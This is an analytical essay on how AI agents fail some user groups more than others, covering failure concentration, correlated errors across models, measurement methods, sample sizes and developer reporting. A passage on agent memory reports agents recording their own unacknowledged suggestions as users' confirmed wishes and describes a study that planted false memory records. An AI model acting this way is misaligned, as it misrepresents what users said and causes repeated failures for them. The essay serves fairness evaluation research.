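A group's average failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread among its members. Suppose two groups of 100 people each use agents, everyone delegates 100 tasks a year, and the agents fail 5% of the tasks in both groups. In the first group, the rate is 5% for everyone, so each person can expect about five failures. In the second, it is 1% for 90 people and 41% for the other ten, who suffer 410 of the group's 500 failures. Comparing the averages would show no difference between the groups, even though the agent is close to useless for those ten people. Repeated losses also do more damage to people without savings, because a second loss may come before they have recovered from the first.

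The group gaps reported so far could reflect errors spread across a group or concentrated on a few of its members. In the shop test, for example, the lower success rate of AAVE speakers could mean slightly worse service for most of them or much worse service for a few. Each person attempted only four tasks, which is too few to tell.

Some people will have a bad year by chance. If every task has a 5% chance of failing and everyone delegates 20 tasks a year, about 36% of people will have no failures and 8% will have three or more. Concentration of failures is a problem when the same people also do badly the next year or after switching to another agent.

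### Small differences over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. So a user whose agent is slightly less reliable at each step can have far more failed tasks.

| Steps | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Failure gap in points | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 2.0 |
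| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 15 | 1.8 |
| 70 | 49% | 24% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 | 1.1 |

The gap peaks at around 70 steps and then shrinks, because the agent fails both users most of the time.

The formula assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next, and that the agent never recovers from an error. If the agent repaired half of its errors, success over 20 steps would rise to 90% for the first user and 82% for the second, and the gap would fall from 15 points to about 9. But recovery may also be unequal. An agent that needs the user's help to repair an error will repair fewer for someone who can't read its English progress messages. If it repaired half of the first user's errors and a fifth of the second's, the gap would be 18 points, larger than the 15 points with no recovery.

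Current agents don't recover well unless they get a signal that they have gone wrong. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, found that most eventually got past explicit error messages but tended to lose track of details when no message appeared. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studied agents working across several computer programs. Their high-level mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the last step. When six models took over a task they had already got wrong, they noticed the problem without a hint in only 20% to 38% of cases.

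Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined failed runs from three agent tests and estimated that in 20% to 48% of them, depending on the test, the agent repeated or built on its earlier mistakes. These are rough estimates based on other researchers' notes. If the first error has ruined the task, later ones don't change the success rate, but they can leave the user with more to undo.

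Errors are also not independent when one step is impossible for a particular person. Suharti's agent might fill in every field of the clinic's form correctly except "Family name", where it would get stuck on every attempt. The agent's average reliability across all users and fields could still be 99%.

### When every service fails the same person

When an agent fails someone, they can often try another, but this helps only if the second agent works for them. Suppose that three agents each fail 100 of the same 1,000 users. If the failures are independent, about one person (0.1%) has no agent that works. If all three agents fail the same people, 100 people (10%) have none. Each agent's failure rate is 10% in both cases.

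*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested for this pattern in nine commercial AI systems from companies such as Google, Amazon and IBM. It used their results on 11 datasets between 2020 and 2022, with three systems tested on each dataset. The systems recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text. The study compared how often all three systems failed on the same input with how often they would have done so if each had failed independently at its own rate.

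On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would be expected to fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. Joint failure was more common than independence would predict in all 11 datasets.

Improvements mostly reached cases that at least one other system already handled. When a system improved from one year to the next, both its rivals failed on 27% of the cases it could have fixed, but on an average of only 10% of the cases it did fix. For example, Amazon's system became more accurate on a set of customer reviews between 2020 and 2021. It began to correctly classify 78 reviews that both rivals got wrong, but it also began to misclassify 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong did not change.

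Some cases are harder than others, so even systems with nothing in common would fail on some of the same ones. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty partly explained the joint failures. All three systems failed more often on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed on some that the labellers found easy. For difficulty alone to explain the results, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average.

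In a further test on 656 images of skin lesions, two models both failed on the darkest skin 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they both failed slightly less often than independent errors would predict. The errors of two dermatologists coincided even more than the models' did, but the overlap was similar for all skin tones rather than concentrated on one group.

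All of these systems were classifiers, which only label inputs. An agent can ask for clarification, and its user can rephrase a request, so fewer of its failures may be final. The datasets also consist of recordings, images and texts, so they show that the systems all fail on the same inputs, but not that they repeatedly fail the same people.

#### Following people from one employer to the next

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) follows individuals across their applications, using records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played a set of online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce.

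These people were suitable for some jobs. The researchers had 495 of the company's models score a sample of 939 applicants, and 52 models recommended even the least successful applicant. But people apply for only a few jobs. In a simulation where applicants chose jobs realistically, they had to apply for 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

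In an earlier experiment that sent made-up applications to 108 large US companies, the number of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This suggests that sharing a supplier, pymetrics, mattered, although the two studies also covered different jobs and hiring stages. One likely reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in every application during that time. But a rejection is not necessarily an error, and these algorithms, too, were classifiers rather than agents.

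### Language models that go wrong together

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A user who gives up on one agent and tries another may therefore get the same model.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% would be expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% by chance). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

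Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, so not all of these rejections may be errors.

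Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails the same task, whether or not their wrong answers match. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) and on 7.9% of coding tasks. At least one model solved each of the others, but it was hard to know which one to ask. On an easier mix of questions, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing among 15 models. The best method captured only 9% of the possible gain over always using the single best model, and even that could be due to chance. A user whom one agent has failed probably can't choose among models any better than these methods did.

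*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that such studies don't account enough for how difficult the questions are. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between models' errors shrank sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they also showed that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because a question that one family of models gets wrong looks difficult if the study includes only that family. Whether models fail together because they are similar or because the questions are hard matters for choosing a remedy, but it matters less to the user, who has no working service in either case.

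These studies concern questions with right answers. The closest evidence on agents is *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,244 failures by 22 combinations of models and software. Some of the same faults appeared in models from different companies. For example, agents running on Grok 4.5 and agents running on Qwen3.8-Max kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they had to deliver. The study doesn't vary the user, so it can't show whether these faults affect the same people.

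In the voice tests, accented and older voices lowered success much more with some providers' agents than with others, so callers with those voices could gain a lot by choosing the right provider. Researchers would need to have the same people use several agents to find out how many people have no good option, and none of the agent studies described here does this.

### Mistakes that an agent remembers

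Many personal agents store information about their users for later tasks. This can save a user from repeating an unusual spelling, but it can also cause repeated failures after a single misunderstanding, such as when an agent records the address of a user's sister as the user's own.

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted such errors in the memory of an agent running on a small open model to see how long they would last. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the distorted records were still there. The errors raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the false record. When asked to find the fault without any feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. Because the errors were planted, these figures don't show how often agents form false memories on their own.

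Agents create false memories on their own. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had stored. When the agents stored a suggestion of their own that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as a confirmed fact 86% to 100% of the time. For example, an agent might suggest sending future orders to a customer's sister's house, get no answer, and later treat the suggestion as the customer's wish.

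An agent's memories can also go out of date. In an example from *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a user's taste had changed from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the agent still recommended a historical biography. An outdated address or income figure would do more harm than an outdated taste in books. People who move often or have irregular earnings are likely to suffer more from this kind of error because they have more details that can go out of date, but none of these studies compares groups of users.

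Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that restoring the stored record did more to stop an error from spreading than correcting the conversation alone, and that doing both almost eliminated it. Deleting one entry can also fail because the agent may already have written new entries based on it (*More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026). A user would need to see what the agent has stored and where each entry came from, in a form that works with a screen reader and in a language they can read.

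### One repair for many services

One repair to a shared model can also help everyone who depends on it. If ten phone agents use the same speech recogniser and its developer teaches it to wait through a stutter, callers who stutter could get better service from all ten. Staufer and colleagues add that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly argues that using a single algorithm in hiring could make discrimination easier to detect and remove.

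Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people, because when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. This argument works for jobs but not for most agent tasks. When an agent fails to get one customer a refund, no other customer gets it instead, so the number of people without a working service can rise. They accept that more people would lose out under a shared algorithm if everyone above a fixed score got a job, and most agent tasks are closer to that case.

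The advantage also depends on somebody noticing the fault and choosing to fix it. Kathleen Creel, who worked on the study by Toups and colleagues, says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that software providers may not know their systems all fail the same people. Each company sees only its own results. An update to a shared model can introduce a new fault into every service that uses it at once.

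Fixing the cause of an error doesn't correct what agents have already stored. An improved speech recogniser would transcribe "fifteen Oak Street" correctly, but an agent that had saved the address as "fifty Oak Street" could keep sending parcels there until somebody changed the record.

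## How to measure unequal failure

The same test results can make an agent look fair or unfair, depending on which measure a researcher picks. Three are useful.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure gap | Group B's failure rate minus group A's | How many more of every 100 tasks go wrong for group B? |
| Failure ratio | Group B's failure rate divided by group A's | How many times as likely is a task to fail for group B? |
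| Harm-weighted gap | Group B's average harm per task minus group A's | How much more does group B lose per task? |

Suppose an old agent fails 40% of group A's tasks and 50% of group B's, and its replacement fails 1% and 3%. The failure gap shrinks from 10 points to 2, but the failure ratio rises from 1.25 to 3. Both groups are far better off with the new agent, so the ratio alone would be misleading. It is still useful because it suggests that the developer fixed most of group A's problems and missed one that mainly affects group B. The ratio of success rates (99% to 97%) would barely show this. Anyone who publishes a gap or a ratio should therefore publish both failure rates too.

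The harm-weighted gap also takes account of how bad the failures are:

harm per task = Σₖ rₖ × wₖ

Here rₖ is the share of tasks that end in an error of severity k, and wₖ is the weight for that severity. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 tasks in each group, with errors graded by their final effect. A mistake that the user caught and reversed would count as minor.

| Severity | Weight | Errors, group A | Errors, group B |
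|---|---|---|---|
| Minor (a parcel arrives late) | 1 | 80 | 60 |
| Moderate (the wrong product arrives) | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Serious (a payment goes to a stranger) | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| All failures | | 91 | 91 |
| Total harm | | 280 | 910 |

The failure gap is zero and the failure ratio is 1, but group B suffers more than three times as much harm. The harm-weighted gap is 0.63 per task. If the weights are in dollars, harm per task is expected harm divided by the number of tasks delegated.

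### Another group, or the same person without the agent

These measures all compare one group with another. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to compare its results with what they could do without it. For example, the computer-use agent that did much worse than sighted people working alone came close to what blind and low-vision people achieved alone.

The agent has to be compared with a realistic alternative. If a shop closes its phone line when it introduces an agent, that alternative is the phone line. Customers could be worse off with the agent than they were with the phone line, even if the agent is better than no service at all.

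The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose people in both groups complete 60% of a set of tasks on their own. With an agent, group A completes 95% and group B completes 80%. The agent serves group B worse, with a failure rate 15 percentage points higher than group A's, but it still raises group B's completion rate by 20 points.

#### The levelling-down objection

The developer could close that gap by withdrawing the agent. Both groups would then be back at 60%, which is equal but worse for everybody. Philosophers use cases like this to make the levelling-down objection, a name that Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, credits to Derek Parfit. The objection holds that bringing better-off people down to the level of the worse off improves nothing in any respect, even though it increases equality, so equality can't be valuable in itself.

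Temkin replies that the objection gets much of its force from the assumption that a situation can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. As a counterexample, he compares a situation where vicious sinners fare better than saints with one where everyone gets what they deserve. The first seems worse in one respect, even if the saints fare equally well in both. If justice can matter in this way, so can equality. But Temkin doesn't think we should blind everyone who can see because some people are blind, since equality is one value among several and others can outweigh it. On this view, the 15-point gap is a fault in the agent, but group B's 20-point gain is a strong reason to keep the agent.

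Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that, in practice, common technical methods for making models fair often "level down", which means they make a model less accurate for the better-served group without helping the other. In cancer screening, a model changed in this way misses more cancers in the better-served group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that levelling down can be justified when people compete for something scarce, because one group's advantage is then another's loss. This may apply to agents that haggle with each other, since weakening the stronger agent would get the other side a better price.

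Withholding a service from everyone can also work as temporary pressure. When opponents of same-sex marriage sued Benton County, Oregon, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the law, which pressed the state to extend marriage to everyone. A developer could hold back an agent until it works acceptably for every group. The well-served group is often most of the market, so the developer would have a strong reason to hurry. This seems reasonable if the fix takes weeks, but if it takes years, group B goes without a useful agent for all that time.

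Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum standard for every group and improve the system for any group below it. With a minimum success rate of 90%, the developer in the example would have to raise group B's rate by 10 points and could leave group A's unchanged. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses combining equality with a baseline for each group, which also rules out levelling down. For agents, a sensible baseline is the success rate each group would have with its realistic alternative to the agent.

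### Four ways to collect the evidence

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Real users with set tasks | How often the agent fails each group on the same tasks | What caused the gap, or how people act when their own money is at stake |
| Paired test with rewritten requests | Whether wording alone changes the result | How often real people write that way |
| Simulated users | Which faults appear over thousands of conversations | Any group's true failure rate |
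| Records of real use | What people delegate and what goes wrong | How the agent would do on tasks that people kept to themselves |

Studies with real users give the most direct estimate of how much failure rates differ between groups. In the shop test, Seshadri and colleagues randomly assigned each participant two harder and two easier tasks, so neither dialect group systematically got the harder ones. The main drawback is the time required, since four tasks took each person 35 to 40 minutes. Participants also work from written instructions and may copy their wording, which would hide some differences in how they normally phrase requests.

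A paired test costs less and is better at isolating a cause, provided the rewrite changes only the wording. In Chen and colleagues' email tests, a program masked details such as usernames, addresses and times before changing a request's grammar, then restored them exactly. Other software checked that the rewrites kept every number. Two researchers independently judged whether 120 of the style rewrites had the same meaning as the originals, and they agreed in every case.

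The team also included plain rewrites that should have made no difference. Only one of 12 such comparisons with the main model showed a significant change, close to what chance would produce. Without this control, a researcher could mistake an agent's sensitivity to any rewording for a problem with dialect.

Caricaturing a dialect is harder to avoid. Chen and colleagues describe their worst-case dialect versions as stress tests rather than samples of how people write. It is better to give speakers of the dialect the facts of the task and ask them to type the request as they would to a company. Their versions will vary more, so someone has to check that no facts have changed.

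Researchers can run tens of thousands of conversations with simulated users, but a large sample doesn't correct bias in how those users behave. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a spread nearly as wide as the dialect gap they found among real people. The simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for real people, and they represented some groups less accurately than others. Telling the model to play a member of a particular group doesn't reliably fix this, because earlier studies that Seshadri and colleagues reviewed found that such instructions can produce stereotypes.

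Records of real use show what people want done. Researchers can also use them to compare models fairly. Kodandaram and colleagues, for example, reran blind users' commands on four other models, starting each run from a fresh copy of the program. Someone still has to decide which runs succeeded, and in that study the graders first did every task themselves to establish the necessary steps.

### Different tasks, avoided tasks and missing data

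Groups often delegate different tasks, and this can hide a gap in failure rates or create one. In this invented example, group B has learned not to give the agent hard tasks.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, share of tasks | 50% | 50% | |
| Group A, failure rate | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Group B, share of tasks | 90% | 10% | |
| Group B, failure rate | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |

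Group B seems to get better service, although the agent fails more often for group B on both easy and hard tasks. The usual correction is to calculate both groups' failure rates using the same mix of tasks. With half easy and half hard tasks, the failure rate would be 17% for group B and 11% for group A.

The uncorrected rates still matter, because people can't always choose easy tasks. Someone with irregular earnings may have to fill in the difficult version of a benefit form. If an agent makes more errors on difficult forms, it will fail that person more often, even if it handles identical forms the same way for everyone.

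Reweighting can't help with tasks that a group never delegates. The blind participants who didn't let an agent do their banking had no banking failures to count. Researchers can fill this gap by assigning such tasks in a test with play money. In field studies, they can also ask people what they decided not to delegate.

Companies often don't know which group a customer belongs to. A shop, for example, has little reason to record a customer's dialect or disability. A company could guess from names, addresses or writing style, but wrong guesses make a gap look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the company misclassifies 20% of each, a true gap of 10 percentage points in failure rates will appear as 6. Asking a random sample of customers is usually better, as long as answering is voluntary and the company stores the answers separately from customer accounts. The estimate may still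 be off, because customers who decline may differ from those who answer.

### How many tasks a test needs

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of tasks needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

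The number of tasks needed per group is (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' success rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Telling a 50% success rate from a 45% one therefore takes 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 tasks per group.

This assumes that every task is independent. If each person does several tasks, results from the same person will tend to be alike, so another task from that person adds less information than a task from somebody new. The required number of tasks has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With four tasks per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6.

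| Rates to tell apart | Independent tasks per group | Tasks per group at four per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% success | 1,560 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% serious errors | 23,500 | 37,600 | 9,400 |

Giving each person more tasks helps only up to a point. With 20 tasks each, the success-rate comparison would still need about 375 people per group. Even with unlimited tasks per person, it would need at least 312, because more tasks from the same few people can't show how much the rest of the group varies.

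A paired test needs far fewer tasks than an unpaired one because it compares each task with itself. If rewording the tasks turns 10% of them from success to failure and 5% from failure to success, about 470 tasks, each run in both wordings, would be enough to detect the five-point drop in success. The result would show the effect of the wording, not a difference between groups of people.

Most existing studies with people are much too small to detect a five-point gap. Assuming the same correlation, a test with 40 people per group and four tasks per person has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is about 20 points or more. A significant gap found in a small study is also likely to be an overestimate, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

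Researchers can analyze the results with a mixed model, a statistical method that can estimate how much results vary between people and between tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, tried mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks, and found that this method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

#### Rare, severe harm

Direct tests with people can't realistically show whether a rare disaster is twice as common in one group as in another. Even if an agent makes no serious errors in 1,000 independent tasks, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, three times the lower rate in the table.

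Developers could instead count near misses, such as wrong account numbers that somebody corrects before the money leaves. These are more common, and distinguishing a 2% near-miss rate from a 4% rate takes only about 1,140 independent tasks per group. But equal near-miss rates don't guarantee equal harm, because one group may catch fewer of its errors in time. For the worst errors, limiting what the agent can do, such as by capping payments to new recipients, makes more sense than waiting for proof that the errors affect groups unequally.

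#### Overlapping groups

The required sample size also grows quickly when groups overlap. Two dialects, three age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability make 12 groups. With 625 people in each, a study would need 7,500 participants. If researchers then tested 12 independent comparisons at the 5% level, they would have a 46% chance of finding at least one false gap.

In the shop test, for example, the dialect gap for AAVE speakers was 10.5 points wider among people aged 55 and over than among those under 35. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the disparity grows significantly with age, but they tested the gap separately in different age groups, which doesn't show whether one gap is larger than another. With only 22 older AAVE speakers and about 40 people in each of the other groups, the 10.5-point difference has a standard error of roughly 11 points. The gap among older people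 is probably real, but the evidence that it exceeds the gap among younger people is weak.

### Weighting errors by severity

The simplest way to weight errors is to add up the money each one costs and the time it takes to fix. This works for a misdirected parcel but not for a missed medical appointment or a private message sent to the wrong person. For those, researchers can ask people to make trade-offs. If a typical person would accept 100 late parcels to avoid one payment to a stranger, the payment gets 100 times the weight of a late parcel.

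The weights depend on the task as well as the type of error. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention rabies, where doctors treat patients even after a negative test because a missed case is so dangerous. In breast screening, however, unnecessary treatment can do serious harm. Similarly, an agent that omits an action may do little harm when tidying a calendar but a lot when renewing a benefit.

The people who bear the losses should have the main say in setting the weights. A developer that sets them alone has an incentive to treat its agent's most common errors as trivial. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that evaluations without meaningful input from affected communities can reflect the researchers' assumptions. A panel of users could set the weights, with extra places for the groups that stand to lose most. The developer would supply facts, such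 as how often banks recover mistaken transfers.

The weights given to errors can also be the same for everyone or vary by group. A mistaken $200 payment, for example, does more damage to a household without savings. Both versions are worth calculating, because common weights show whether the agent makes worse errors for one group, while group-specific weights show which group suffers more, including from differences in wealth that the developer didn't cause.

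People will disagree about how to weight errors by severity, but the conclusion may not depend on the exact weights. In the earlier table, group B has 20 fewer minor errors, 15 more moderate ones and 5 more serious ones. Group B therefore suffers more harm under any weights that count moderate and serious errors as worse than minor ones. With weights of 1, 3 and 10, for example, group B's total is 195 and the other group's is 120.

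The size of the harm-weighted gap is much less certain, because it can depend on a few errors. Six serious errors account for 600 of group B's 910 units of harm, and another 1,000 tasks could easily produce three or ten serious errors instead. Researchers should therefore publish the number of errors at each severity beside the weighted total.

### What developers report by group

Current guidance calls for results by group only in limited circumstances. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its performance for specific groups "when appropriate", according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, so a job applicant may never see them. The Act's high-risk duties, including this one, have been postponed and probably don't cover ordinary shopping agents.

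In January 2026, the US agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance for testing language models and agents. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups objected in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They asked for performance figures by protected class in high-stakes areas such as housing and lending, and for monitoring after release. The alliance had tested how language models recommend homes to buyers and found that people checking the raw data caught faults that automated scoring missed.

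A later draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes how an organisation can design a test of real-world impact around its own objectives. The framework covers agents, but an organisation that doesn't make equal service one of its objectives could presumably follow the method without measuring whether its agent serves users equally.

Developers have published little of this information. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, on a scale from 0 (nothing) through 1 (a vague mention) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Reporting on differences in performance between groups averaged between 0.55 and 0.82 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Outside researchers' evaluations were much more detailed. One developer interviewed for the study said that companies often run such evaluations only if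 they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. The study covers the underlying models, so it doesn't show what companies disclose about finished agents.

An agent's system card is its developer's published account of how it tested the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only four of 30 widely used agents had their own card by the end of 2025: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. ChatGPT Agent's card covers fairness, but fairness benchmarks often look for stereotypes in a model's answers rather than compare how many tasks the agent completes for each group. The review predates Muse and Dots, so newer cards may be better.

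Researchers can't calculate a group's failure rate from incident databases, even if every entry named the group affected, because the databases don't record how many tasks succeeded. They also leave out errors that the victim never noticed or reported.

A standard reporting format would make results easier to compare. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" that would state which kinds of prompts the evaluators used, how much the results varied between runs, how often the system refused to answer, and which version they tested. For agents, the card should also give the number of people and tasks in each group, since a finding of "no significant difference" means little when a group has only 22 people.

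### A test protocol for one agent

Suppose a shop wants to know whether its text-based agent serves speakers of AAVE as well as it serves speakers of Standard American English. It could test this as follows.

1. Before testing, publish the groups, the main measure and the standard to meet. The standard might be a 90% success rate for each dialect group, with neither group doing worse than it does with the shop's staffed chat.
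2. Draw 470 past requests from the shop's records, covering both common tasks and ones that are hard to undo. Remove personal details and set up a copy of the shop's database, so that mistakes cost nothing.
3. Run a paired test. Ask speakers of each dialect to type the requests in their own words, check that the facts match, and run every version three times. Separate omissions from wrong details, and fix any obvious faults before recruiting more people.
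4. Recruit 625 speakers of each dialect, half of them aged 55 or over. Give each person four random tasks to do with the agent and one to do through the staffed chat. This is enough to detect a gap of five points between the dialects, or about seven points among older people.
5. After each task, ask the participant whether everything was done correctly, then compare the answer with the database. This gives the share of errors that each group fails to notice.
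6. Have two reviewers grade the severity of every failure without knowing the participant's group, using weights set by a panel of customers.
7. Publish the number of people, tasks and failures in each group, the failure gap and ratio, the share of errors unnoticed and the harm-weighted gap, all with margins of error. Give the results for older AAVE speakers separately.
8. If a group falls below the standard, improve the agent for that group and keep the staffed chat open in the meantime. Withdraw the agent for tasks where it does worse than the staff.
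9. After launch, check a random sample of completed tasks as well as complaints, investigate every serious error, and repeat the paired test whenever the underlying model changes.

Paying the participants in step 4 would cost about $15,600, at ten minutes a task and an assumed rate of $15 an hour. Finding them may be harder, because the protocol calls for about 312 AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, roughly 14 times as many as Seshadri and colleagues managed to recruit. The shop would probably need several months and help from community organisations.

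## Whether more capable agents narrow or widen the gap

Suppose an agent completes 80% of group A's tasks and 70% of group B's, and its successor completes 96% and 92%. Whether the successor serves the groups more equally depends on how equality is measured and how much people use the new agent.

| | Old agent | New agent, same use | New agent, ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per person | 10 | 10 | 100 |
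| Failures per person, group A | 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Failures per person, group B | 3 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Failure gap in points | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Failure ratio | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra failures for a member of group B | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |

As in the earlier example of an agent and its replacement, the gap shrinks while the ratio grows. If people delegate as much as before, a member of group B has fewer extra failures than with the old agent. But people tend to delegate more to an agent that works. If they delegate more than 2.5 times as much, a member of group B has more extra failures than before, and at ten times as much, four instead of one.

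Group B is probably still better off with the new agent despite the eight failures, because its members now get 92 tasks done instead of seven.

### The argument that the gap will close

The argument that more capable agents will narrow the gap rests on three premises. When success rates approach 100%, no group can be far behind. What a model learns in English also helps it in Yoruba, so general progress reaches everyone. And a better agent checks with the user when it is unsure, which should be most useful to the people it is most likely to misunderstand.

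#### Scores near the ceiling

The gap in failure rates between two groups can't be larger than the worse-served group's failure rate. If an agent fails 8% of tasks for group B, the worse-served group, the gap is at most eight points. Lowering that failure rate therefore lowers the maximum possible gap.

On long jobs, though, agents still score far below the maximum. AutomationBench tests whether an agent can complete a whole office workflow across programs such as email and a customer database. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 9.9% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 15.5%, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 completed 17.4%, according to Anthropic's system card for that model and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version of it with fewer safeguards.

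When success rates are far below the ceiling, more capable agents can widen the gap. In the earlier 70-step task, one wrong step ruins the whole task. Suppose the agent is always twice as likely to get a step wrong for group B.

| Errors per step, A and B | Success, group A | Success, group B | Failure gap in points | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 6% | 0.3% | 5 | 1.1 |
| 1% and 2% | 49% | 24% | 25 | 1.5 |
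| 0.1% and 0.2% | 93% | 87% | 6 | 1.9 |

As the agent improves, the gap grows from 5 points to 25 and then falls back to 6. The failure ratio rises throughout, approaching the two-to-one disadvantage that group B had at every step from the beginning. The worst agent failed nearly everybody, which hid that disadvantage. A rising failure ratio is weak evidence that a developer has neglected a group, because the ratio can also rise when the developer improves the agent by the same proportion for everyone.

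#### Skills that carry over between languages

The longest record of how language gaps have changed comes from *Multilingual support*, Anthropic's guide for software developers. It gives scores on translated versions of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In October 2025, the guide listed models up to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had added Claude Sonnet 4.5 by July 2026, and by November it had switched to the 5.5 models and a different version of the test, Global-MMLU. The table follows the mid-sized Sonnet models and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score.

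| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 96.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 97.6% | 94.2% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Global-MMLU) | 99.0% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |

Yoruba, a West African language with little training text, started furthest behind and gained the most. The Yoruba score of Haiku, the smallest model in the family, rose from 46.1% of its English score to 52.7% and then 87.0% over successive versions. But Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 in both Yoruba and Swahili.

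Some of this may come from changes in the testing. Sonnet 3.5 answered without the extended reasoning that later models used, and Sonnet 5.5 ran at its highest reasoning setting. The change of test is less of a concern, because Sonnet 4.6 was also tested on Global-MMLU and its Yoruba score was 84% of its English score, between the results for Sonnet 4.5 on the old test and Sonnet 5.5 on the new one.

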